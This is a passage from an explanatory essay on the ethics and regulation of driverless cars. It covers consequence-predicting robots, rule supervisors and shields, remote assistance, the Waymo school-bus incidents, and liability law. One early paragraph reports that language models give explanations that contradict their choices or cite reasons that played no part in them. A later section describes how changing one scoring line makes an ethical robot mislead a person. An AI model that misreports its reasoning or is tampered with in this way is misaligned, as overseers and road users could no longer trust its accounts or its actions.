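Language models can also be sensitive to wording. Kilov and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which researchers reversed models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. Those models are several generations old, but a similar problem could arise in a car. If one component describes the scene to another in words, "a man is waving in the road" and "an officer is directing traffic" might lead to different decisions about the same person.

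A written explanation would help investigators find such a fault if it describes what actually produced the decision. In the trolley study by Ding and colleagues, the explanation contradicted the answer in 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the moral instruction. Checking for contradictions catches only the obvious failures, because a model can give a plausible reason that supports its choice but played no part in it. Researchers see only a summary of the reasoning from many commercial models, and *MoReBench* had to grade such summaries for some of its models.

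A language model may identify the right action without taking it. Lazar separates the ability to recognise reasons from the disposition to act on them, and Snoswell and colleagues argue that language models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. One possible cause is over-obedience. Lazar reports that training models to follow rules also makes them insist that users comply with absurd or unjust rules. If that habit carried over to driving, a car might be able to explain that a police officer's signal overrides a red light and still wait for green.

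There is some evidence that better answers can lead to better driving. Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained two models on their traffic-rule questions and then had them plan paths for recorded city drives. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell by 17% for both models, from 3.24 to 2.68 metres for one and from 3.06 to 2.53 metres for the other. Training on an older set of questions about single rules produced more than half of this improvement, so practice with conflicting rules added less than half. The remaining distance is greater than the width of most cars, although a planned path can differ from a human driver's and still be safe. There is less room for such differences next to a fire hose with two firefighters beyond it.

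## Do combined designs and human helpers fill the gaps?

A model that usually picks the right action may be good enough to drive on public roads if something else catches its mistakes. That could be a simulator that predicts the result of each action, a set of rules that blocks forbidden actions, or a remote operator who responds when the car's confidence in its choice is low. All of these are in use or have at least worked in a laboratory, but they also introduce new kinds of failure.

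### A robot that predicts consequences

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they called a consequence engine. Twice a second, the simulator predicted what each of about 30 possible next moves would lead to over the next ten seconds, for the robot and anyone nearby. A separate layer of logic then favoured some moves and ruled out others. The robot's ordinary controller could work without either part, but it would then act without predictions of what its moves would lead to.

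Their example is a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The software rates the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

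If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move least dangerous for the human, which here is "ahead right", because a slow collision keeps the human out of the hole.

In the laboratory, a second robot played the human, and the hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in the software. In every run, the first robot left its route and cut across the second robot's path, setting off the second robot's collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole.

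The team then added a second "human", so two robots headed for the hole at once. In 33 runs, the rescuing robot saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to a blog post about the paper (Winfield, 2014). These counts match the paper, which reports at least one rescue in about 58% of runs and two in 9%.

The robot had time to rescue one of the two. But it often set off towards one, turned towards the other and reached neither, which Winfield calls dithering. It recalculated from scratch every half-second, and nothing in the program favoured finishing a rescue it had begun. Its successes came from small accidental differences in the robots' starting positions and timing. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. Still, under almost any ethical theory,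 picking one at random and sticking to it is better than losing both, which happened in 42% of the runs.

A car's planner also starts again several times a second, so it could switch back and forth in the same way, for example between making room for an ambulance and making room for a fire engine. A small penalty for changing plans would help. It can't be too large, though, because the robot also needed to recalculate to correct its errors. Its simulator assumed that the others would keep moving in a straight line, which they didn't quite do, and starting again removed the error that had built up.

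The advantage of a simulator is that nobody has to write a rule for each danger it can represent. These tests were easy to simulate. An overhead tracking system supplied everyone's position, and the team had programmed in the hole. The simulator ran on a laptop about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could cover 300 seconds, which the team divided into 30 moves of ten seconds each. At that speed, half a second would also be enough to simulate each of the three options in the street scene for a minute, long enough to include the ambulance's delay. But a street is much harder to simulate than an empty arena, and predictions a minute ahead would be poor.

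The rule itself would need changing for a car. The robot's safety counts only if the human is equally safe under every option. The robot would therefore choose a move that reduced the danger to a bystander from 4 to 3, even if it raised the danger to the robot from 0 to 10. That may be fine for an empty robot, but a car can have a passenger.

### Changing one line

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) showed how easily someone could misuse such a design. Two 60 cm tall humanoid robots played a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. The first robot played a person who had to choose between two buttons on the floor without knowing which was correct. The second was a helper that had this information. The helper predicted the first robot's choice from the direction it walked, then simulated five actions of its own: doing nothing,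 walking to either button, or pointing at either button. If the first robot was heading for the wrong button, the helper waved its arms and pointed to the correct one.

Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the line of code that scores the outcomes. When it scored the helper's own winnings, the helper went to the correct button itself and got in her way. When it scored her losses as gains, which takes only a minus sign, the helper pointed her to the wrong button.

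They concluded that the risk of tampering raises "serious doubts" about building ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other robots that could endanger people. A dishonest manufacturer, an owner with access to the settings, or a hacker attacking a whole fleet might tamper with the system. They accepted that hackers can attack any car, but argued that explicit ethics concentrates a car's behaviour in a few rules, which makes the car easier to turn into a weapon.

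This seems a better argument for protecting the code than for leaving ethics out of it. An ordinary planner also contains a number that penalises hitting pedestrians, and reversing its sign would be at least as dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a robot could check its ethical rules with a secure server and run without them if the check fails, although they doubt this would stop a hacker who had stolen the keys. A car running without its ethical rules would still need its ordinary collision avoidance. It might then ignore a patient in an ambulance, but it would not deliberately drive at anyone.

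### A supervisor for a learned driver

Winfield says in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* that consequences are convenient because a robot can estimate them, and that it is much harder to see how to build a robot with duties. One answer is to have written rules check the actions that a learned policy proposes. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built such a checker in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and Neufeld (2022) explains how it works in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*.

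Suppose that the car in the street scene has a learned policy, and the policy proposes SIDE because changing lanes was usually the quickest way to make room in training. With some invented rules, the decision would go as follows:

1. **Facts.** The software describes the scene as a list of statements: the light is red, an officer is waving this car on, and a hose lies across the next lane.
2. **Rules.** The supervisor adds rules about what a driver must do. Proceeding on red is forbidden, driving over a hose is forbidden, and a driver must follow an officer's signal, which takes priority over the light. It also adds rules about what counts as what. GO counts as proceeding and as following the signal, and SIDE counts as driving over a hose. Finally, it adds that the car can take only one action at a time.
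3. **Proof.** A theorem prover works out what follows. SIDE is forbidden because of the hose. GO is obligatory because the officer's signal overrides the light. STAY is forbidden because the car can't both stay and go.
4. **Choice.** The supervisor removes SIDE and STAY, and the policy picks the best remaining action, which is GO.

The logic is designed to handle exceptions, which are common in traffic law. Neufeld's example is that a driver may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A person understands at once that the second rule is an exception to the first, but a program also needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding, and a definition of "safe".

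Small differences in wording matter here too. If the designers had written the officer's signal as a *permission* to pass the red light, both STAY and GO would be allowed. If the policy then proposed STAY, the car would stay, because a supervisor of this kind overrides only forbidden actions.

Research on "shielding" makes that principle explicit. According to *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield gives a set of allowed actions for each state. The policy's choice stands unless it is outside that set, in which case the system replaces it, for example with the allowed action that the policy rates highest. The layer that checks Waymo's trajectories for collisions and legality seems to do a similar job. If that kind of layer contains only prohibitions, and standing still breaks none of them, it can change GO to STAY but never STAY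 to GO. A shield for emergency scenes would therefore need duties to act as well as prohibitions.

When every action breaks a rule, Neufeld's supervisor scores the actions by how much of the rule system they violate and allows only those that violate the least. If each option breaks one rule and every violation counts the same, the options tie, so the designers would have to rank or weight the rules, as they do in a rulebook.

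### Looking further than the next step

Neufeld's supervisor needs only labels for what is true now, not a model of how the world will change. This makes it easier to add to an existing system, but also means it may approve a series of lawful steps that ends badly. For example, a car could enter a junction on a green light, get stuck behind a queue, and block an ambulance.

A shield can look ahead if it has a model. The one in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state beforehand and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold. In a grid world with slippery floors and lava, an agent without a shield learned to score reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training, so a good score doesn't guarantee safety even in a very simple world. An agent with a shield set to a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001 rarely fell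 in.

Nobody can list every state of a city street, so these methods need approximations there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) estimates the safety of whole behaviours instead of single steps. In a simplified city simulator, this greatly reduced violations, and the agents still solved their tasks optimally. It has not yet been tested on realistic driving simulators. Neufeld and colleagues first tested their supervisor program in a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which eating ghosts earns points but is forbidden.

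A shield also affects what the policy learns. If the policy proposes SIDE, the shield substitutes GO, and the training program credits the good result to SIDE, the policy wrongly learns to favor SIDE. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises learning from the action the system carried out. Neufeld's paper also uses the supervisor to punish forbidden actions during training, so that the policy learns to avoid them itself. In a simplified Pac-Man, this worked regardless of the size of the punishment.

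A supervisor lets people correct a learned driver without retraining it, and the supervisor's proof shows which rule blocked an action. But like a rulebook, the supervisor still depends on perception for its facts.

### When stopping gets in the way

A car that is unsure can also stop. SAE International, an engineering association, calls this a minimal risk condition in one of its standards. The car typically slows down, pulls over, stops and switches on its hazard lights. The reasoning is that a stopped car is unlikely to hit anyone, which makes sense if a sensor fails or heavy rain blinds the cameras.

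In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that this reasoning assumes everyone else can get around the stationary car. They collected public reports of cases where people could not. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked narrow streets in North Beach, San Francisco. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. A delivery robot also held up a fire engine in Hollywood in 2025.

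The survey's 11 entries can't show how often stopping does harm, because companies and cities report incidents inconsistently. At least three entries also describe the opposite mistake, in which a car moved when it should have stayed still. One is the Cruise crash, where the car dragged the woman after it had already stopped. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that stopping can harm people too, and that a car should compare it with the alternatives. Where the car stops also matters, so a planner could look for a place that leaves room for a fire engine before it gives up on driving.

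Tandon and colleagues want cars to interpret the gestures of people who direct traffic. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, which is fast enough for a car at a red light. But it was tested under controlled conditions with a fixed set of gestures, and nobody knows how well it would work in smoke or with the officer half hidden. They propose that the software report two confidence levels, one for what the gesture means and one for whether the person has the authority to make it. A risk-based planner needs both probabilities to choose between STAY and GO. The second also matters for security, because without it anyone in a reflective vest could send a car through a red light.

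People can also help before the car arrives. The US Department of Transportation runs a data exchange through which local authorities publish lane closures and detours in a form that cars can read. It covers only the places that take part, but where it works, the car doesn't have to infer a closure from a few cones.

### The people who answer

A stopped car can send a request for remote assistance. The helper gives information or advice, and the car's software still does the driving. This differs from teleoperation, in which a person elsewhere steers and brakes.

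*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the office of US senator Edward Markey, is the most detailed public account of these helpers. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026, and all seven refused to say how often their cars need help. Half of Waymo's helpers work overseas and need a local driving licence, not an American one. Waymo had told the Senate that it has helpers in the Philippines. Tesla said its staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

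Markey's office was worried about delays in the connection. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 for those overseas. Another company, May Mobility, reported a worst case of 500. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters for a car that has already stopped. A person probably needs much longer than the connection delay to look at the pictures, understand the scene and answer.

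Queues for remote operators could be a bigger problem. Tandon and colleagues mention a company with 70 on duty at any time. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but a power cut or a large fire can confuse many cars at once. If each operator handles one car, the 71st car has to wait, most likely when ambulances are also busy.

If the connection to the remote helper fails, the car usually enters a minimal risk condition, which here means stopping. A car that has already stopped in front of an ambulance therefore stays there, and remote assistance can't make up for its bad decision to stop.

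### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

Human helpers can also give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based on video.

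An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past before a helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

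The software's first decision was right, and the person whose job was to correct it made it worse. Five human drivers also broke the law, so the human standard isn't always high. Markey's office asks whether the helper had an American driving licence, but this helper was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain the mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

The companies had told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo wrote that its software can reject a helper's suggestions. His office says the incident casts doubt on this, and it does. We should expect such trouble more generally, because a car requests help when its software can't identify what its sensors detect, which is also when the software is least able to recognize a wrong answer.

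One remedy is for the car to treat the helper's answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose the car was 90% sure that the signals were active, and that helpers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time (both numbers are invented). Before the answer, the odds that the signals were active were 9 to 1. A "No" is 19 times as likely if the signals are off as if they are on, so the odds fall to 9 to 19, or about 32%. Waiting would delay an empty car by a few seconds, while driving on would carry about a one in three chance of passing children as they board. The car should wait, or ask a second person.

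### Did the recall work?

Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses a month before. As described earlier, some cars had stopped for a bus and then moved off because the software classified them as being in the way. Waymo told NHTSA in its filing that the feature responsible, which was meant to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses, was older and had not caused the problem before. The problem began with a release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After that, it sometimes predicted that a stopped bus was trying to get past.

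This is a typical danger of combined designs. Making way for priority vehicles is a good rule, and cars need to do it more at emergency scenes. Better predictions are also good in principle, but together the two sent cars past stopped school buses. Testing either part alone might not have revealed the problem. Waymo responded by ranking staying still for a school bus above getting out of the way, and all the affected cars had this change by 17 November 2025.

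Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymos passing its buses and asked the company to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, according to an email to Waymo from Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office. Waymo refused, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the remedy had worked. The agency said that most of the incidents identified in its original investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

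NHTSA's finding shows that the problem continued, but it doesn't show that the remedy had no effect. The first incident Waymo linked to the fault was on 22 September 2025, so the period before the remedy lasted only about eight weeks, and the period after it may have been much longer. Waymo's figure is also hard to interpret, because the months since March include the summer holidays and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. The case on East Oltorf Street suggests one reason the remedy was incomplete. The remedy changed what the software does when it recognises a stopped school bus, but a helper could still tell the car, by answering "No", that there wasn't one.

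### Meaningful human control

A person was involved in the decision on East Oltorf Street, yet it would be odd to say that people were in control of it. Philosophers and engineers use the term "meaningful human control" for what was missing. Suryana and colleagues, whose scoring of human reasons came up earlier, describe two conditions for it:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the reasons of the people who are relevant, including those it affects.
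- **Tracing:** it is possible to assign responsibility for the behaviour to people who are suitably informed and accountable.

Neither condition requires a person to be watching. A car that stays stopped for a school bus because of a written rule tracks the reasons behind that rule, even if no one at the company is monitoring it. A person who approves every decision may not provide control if they can't see the relevant facts.

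On East Oltorf Street, the car tracked the children's safety and the law until it received the helper's answer. It is less clear whether the tracing condition was met. The helper answered wrongly, but the question was narrow and factual. It isn't public whether the helper had a clear view of the stop arms or knew that "No" would send the car past the bus. "Should this car stay where it is?" would have been a better question, because it would have prompted the helper to consider the reasons for stopping.

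The supervisor does well on tracing, since its proof identifies the rule that decided the matter and somebody wrote that rule. But it tracks only the reasons its rules mention. The consequence engine can respond to any danger it can simulate, but when it switched back and forth between two robots, it tracked the reasons for rescuing each and still rescued neither. Tracking therefore has to include acting on the reasons in time.

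At an emergency scene, the people who best understand what a car should do are usually right in front of it. The officers at Guadalupe knew which way the cars should go and why, but their signals had no effect until they had contacted someone off-site.

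## Who sets the priorities, and who answers for the result?

The officers at Guadalupe had legal authority over the traffic, but only Waymo could decide how its software responds to a raised hand. Legislators and regulators have started to take some of these decisions away from companies. Some have specified whose safety comes first, while others let officials order the cars away from an emergency so that fewer cars have to assess the scene.

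### Human life first

In 2016 Germany's transport ministry appointed a commission of 14 experts, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, to draw up ethical rules for automated driving. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Under these rules, protecting human life in an unavoidable accident "enjoys top priority in a balancing of legally protected interests". The commission strictly prohibited any distinction by "personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but added that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

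The last two statements seem to conflict, since reducing the number of injuries can mean hitting one person to spare five. One way to reconcile them is to judge the program before anyone knows who will be in danger. If it lowers the risk for everybody, it doesn't sacrifice anyone in particular.

The commission could only advise, but the German parliament made part of its advice binding by amending the Road Traffic Act, with effect from 28 July 2021. Section 1e requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming one thing or another, the system must consider how important each is, and human life has (in translation) "the highest priority". If human lives are at risk either way, the system may not apply any "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The section doesn't mention numbers, so it leaves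 open whether a car may endanger one person instead of five.

This law only partly settles the street scene. It ranks human life above the hose and the passenger's time, but STAY, GO and SIDE each put somebody's life at risk. The car may not favour a young patient over an old firefighter. It can presumably still consider that the patient is in an ambulance, because that affects how much a delay would hurt them, not how much their life is worth. But the commission's list includes physical constitution, and it isn't obvious how to separate that from a medical emergency.

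Another part of section 1e matters more at a red light. It requires a car that could continue only by breaking traffic law to enter a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor and wait for approval. In Germany, an officer's signal overrides a traffic light, so a car that recognises an officer waving it through can go. Without an officer, the car would probably have to ask for approval while the ambulance waited.

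California gives the car more freedom. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) requires makers to certify that their cars follow traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. A car could cross the red light on its own to let an ambulance through, and in practice its maker decides when that is necessary. The patient in the ambulance is arguably a road user, but the exception may not cover a car that breaks a rule to help someone waiting for water in a burning building, who is not.

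### Rules in Europe, Britain and the United Nations

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an expert group advising the European Commission doubted that regulators could prescribe exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. It wanted them to look at how cars distribute risk in everyday driving and recommended reducing the extra danger that pedestrians and cyclists face. This advice isn't binding, but some of the same thinking appears in the EU's type-approval rules, under which an authority checks a vehicle model before the maker may sell it.

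| Legal text | Operative words | Status |
|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e | Human life has "the highest priority" | In force since July 2021 |
| EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 | Protecting people outside "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside" | In force since September 2022 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" | Passed in May 2024; the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 |
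| UN Regulation No. 157 | No collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" | In force since January 2021, for cars with a driver in the seat |

The EU regulation comes closest to setting a weight, because it forbids a car to put its passengers ahead of people outside. Like the German law, it also bans weighting by personal characteristics. As adopted, it applied only to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles per type per year.

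The British act leaves the details to a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must draw up after consulting road users and others. The standard in the table is one of the aims the principles must serve. The standard works well in the street scene, because a careful and competent driver would go when an officer waved. But regulators could miss the problem entirely if they measured safety by crashes alone. The act's second test, that a car must be able to drive legally as well as safely, helps here because ignoring an officer's signal is an offence.

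The UN regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver stays ready to take over. Like the injury formula, the standard in the table leaves out harm that occurs without a collision. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation that also covers driverless cars and sent it to its parent body for a vote.

### Ordering a fleet out of an area

These texts tell makers what a car should value, but the car also needs to be told about nearby emergencies, such as a shooting two streets away. California's rules on emergency scenes address this need. The state legislature passed them in 2024 as Assembly Bill 1777, which the Office of Assemblymember Ting (2024) called a direct response to incidents in San Francisco, including cars that impeded firefighters and drove into crime scenes. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) included them in the regulations it adopted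 on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), gives responders two main powers:

- **A person to talk to.** The company must answer its emergency line within 30 seconds, and responders beside a car must be able to reach someone through the car just as quickly. That person must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
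- **An emergency geofencing message.** An official can name an address, a junction or a set of coordinates and say how long cars should keep away. Within two minutes, the company "shall issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified".

The 30-second rule responds to past delays. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

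The two-minute rule gives a company two minutes to tell its cars to leave a zone, but sets no deadline for the cars to be gone. This is weaker than the California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which said that any car already inside the zone "must exit". According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that the draft went beyond the statute, so the department reworded it to require companies to direct their fleets rather than empty the area. If cars stay in a zone anyway, the DMV can still restrict or suspend the company's permit.

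Police can also send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. According to the Assembly's paper, these notices carry no set penalty, whereas a human driver would get a fine and could eventually lose their licence.

### Fines from 2028

California's governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The law requires companies to send a technician immediately when a car is obstructing traffic or when a responder asks for one. A city or county can sue a company that fails to do so for up to $5,000 per violation. It can also seek up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

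Both blockages on the night of the Austin shooting lasted only minutes, far short of that limit. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, describes a case closer to the limit. In August 2025, a car was stranded near a grass fire by Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer took about half an hour to get in and move it.

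Thirty minutes is far too long a threshold for a patient in cardiac arrest, and the fine is small compared with the possible harm. On the lower of the earlier estimates, which rests on an invented share of cardiac arrests, delaying an ambulance by a minute adds 0.0006 expected deaths. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million in its cost-benefit analyses, which would put the expected harm from that minute at about $8,000. The maximum fine for obstructing responders for half an hour is therefore less than the expected harm from a minute and a half of delay.

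Other parts of the law may do more good. Companies must have enough communications capacity and staff to handle the largest number of simultaneous requests they plan for, which addresses the queue for remote helpers. They must also report obstructions and response times every quarter, and the DMV must publish a summary for each company. Combined with the mileage that companies already have to report, these reports should make it possible to compare fleets by rate instead of by number of complaints. The law requires remote drivers, but not remote assistants, to be in the United States.

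### Texas

Texas regulates the company more than how its cars act in a particular situation. Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed state authorisation to run driverless cars commercially. To get it, the company must acknowledge in writing that its cars can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. It must also give the state police a plan for how responders should deal with its cars. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) publishes these plans, including Waymo's. If a car breaks a traffic law, the company receives the citation.

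The department can suspend, restrict or revoke an authorisation if a car is unsafe and endangers the public. Driving counts as a danger to the public only if it "has resulted, or is likely to result, in serious bodily injury". Even then, the company first gets time to correct the problem. A car that blocks an ambulance might meet this test, but someone would have to show that the delay was likely to cause a serious injury. Austin's officials did not find this on Nueces.

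Austin had asked for something closer to California's system. In 2025 the city recommended that companies give its public safety staff a 24-hour emergency contact to help set up exclusion zones. TxDMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) records the department's reply that this was outside its authority. The order is dated 18 September 2025, less than six months before the shooting on West Sixth Street. Austin still expected companies to set up a zone around a major scene, but the department's rules gave it no power to order one.

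Congress could replace both approaches. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a bill introduced in July that would require a 30-second hotline nationwide and let officials keep cars out of an area for up to 72 hours, again with two minutes to comply. The federal transport secretary has asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws.

### What is left for the car

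A geofencing order moves part of the judgement from the car to people who know where the emergency is, so the car no longer has to infer a shooting from flashing lights and a crowd. In a rulebook, the order can be a high-priority rule that the car applies using only its own position, without cameras.

California's system depends on someone sending an order for driverless cars to leave an area. In Austin, a Waymo blocked an ambulance about eight minutes after the first emergency call. If California's system had applied there and a dispatcher had sent the order three minutes after that call, the company would have had until minute five to pass it on, leaving the cars about three minutes to get out. That might have been enough, but only if a dispatcher handling a mass shooting had thought of driverless cars within three minutes and drawn the zone in the right place.

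Until the order arrives, the car must rely on its own judgement. It also needs judgement to obey the order, because "leave or avoid" doesn't specify a route. A car inside the zone may have to leave along the street the ambulances are using to get in, and the quickest way out may cross a fire hose. Sometimes the car should pull over and let an ambulance pass before leaving.

A geofence also covers a fixed area, while an ambulance on its way to a patient keeps moving. Nobody will draw a zone around a single red light because one car is in the way. The street scene would therefore be much the same under California's rules. The one improvement is that the officer, who was already standing in front of the car, could get through to a person within 30 seconds.

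### The passenger, the maker or the legislature?

A car that still has to judge for itself needs weights for the people involved, and philosophers disagree about who should choose those weights. Jason Millar argued in *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2014) that a designer who settles such questions for a user is paternalistic, like a doctor who picks a treatment without asking the patient. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed a device that would let passengers choose. They would set a dial anywhere from altruistic (favouring third parties) to egoistic (favouring themselves), with impartial in the middle. The passengers would then make the moral choice and bear some of the legal responsibility for it.

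The invented risks from earlier show how the knob would affect the car's choice in the street scene. GO adds 0.0002 expected deaths for the passenger and the same for a crossing driver, while STAY adds 0.0006 for the patient, on the lower estimate. If the passenger's life counts *k* times as much as anyone else's, the car goes when 0.0002*k* + 0.0002 is less than 0.0006, that is, when *k* is below 2. If the passenger set the knob to 3, the car would stay and keep the ambulance waiting.

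The main objection to the knob at an emergency scene seems to be that the patient doesn't control it. The analogy with medicine depends on patients bearing the risk of their own choices. Gogoll and Müller raised a different objection in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017). They argued that letting people choose their own setting leads to the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues found among car buyers, and concluded that a compulsory setting is in everybody's interest. The EU regulation already seems to rule out any setting with *k* above 1.

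Makers choose most of the weights today. They have the driving data and can correct a mistake across a whole fleet overnight, but they also have a reason to please their customers. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that the company's automated cars would protect the people inside first. After an outcry, the company denied that this was its policy. A maker that adopted such a policy without disclosing it might have avoided the outcry.

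The public could set the priorities through surveys, but these have the wording and sampling problems described earlier. That leaves the legislature, which can at least claim to represent both the patient and the passenger, but would struggle to be precise enough. An engineer can't work out from "human life first" whether *k* should be 1 or 0.5, or what risk a car may take to clear a path for an ambulance. Parliaments are also unlikely to debate a cost function in fine numerical detail.

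Dividing the work among legislatures, regulators and makers seems more realistic. A legislature could set limits, such as the EU's ban on favouring passengers, and a regulator could turn them into numbers, as RSS's developers wanted for braking rates. Makers would choose within those limits and disclose their choices. None of the rules described here yet requires a maker to publish its weights.

### The responsibility gap

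A car with approved weights could still kill someone because it has learned to misread a gesture. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to blame in such a case. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. Neither the makers nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning can fully predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame them for the result.

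Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered three candidates for blame when such a weapon commits a war crime. The programmers didn't choose the act and may have warned that the machine could go wrong. The commanding officer couldn't control which target it picked. The machine can't be punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, since fighting a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths.

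Both arguments are about a particular act, but critics can reply that a company can be blamed for deploying a system carelessly even if it couldn't foresee the particular accident. Waymo can predict that some of its cars will misread officers, especially after filing a recall about it, though it can't predict which car will misread which officer. Putting thousands of cars on the road knowing this is a choice, and we can judge whether the company tested enough, warned the city and staffed its phone lines.

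Injured people can be compensated even when nobody was careless. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper must pay for injuries it causes regardless of fault, up to a limit that is higher for automated driving. In Britain, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay the victim of a self-driving car first and recover the money from the maker afterwards. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

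Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin warned in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015) that holding manufacturers fully liable for crashes could discourage them from building cars that would save lives. They suggested that users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, because everyone who rides in such cars exposes others to some risk. This would reliably compensate victims, but manufacturers would have less reason to fix their mistakes if they didn't bear the cost.

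Money also doesn't close every responsibility gap. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes gaps in blame, in explaining one's actions to others, in public accountability, and in people's sense of duty to prevent harm. The case at Guadalupe involves at least a gap in public accountability, because Waymo has not publicly explained it. Whatever the software did, this gap has nothing to do with machine learning, and a legislature could close it by requiring companies to publish their findings.

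Responsibility for harm is hardest to assign when the harm comes from delay. California requires makers to show that they can pay for injuries and deaths "arising from collisions or accidents", which may not cover an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car. The new fines go to the city or county that sues, so a patient's family would have to bring its own case and prove that the delay caused the injury or death.

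## Does weighing harm require understanding?

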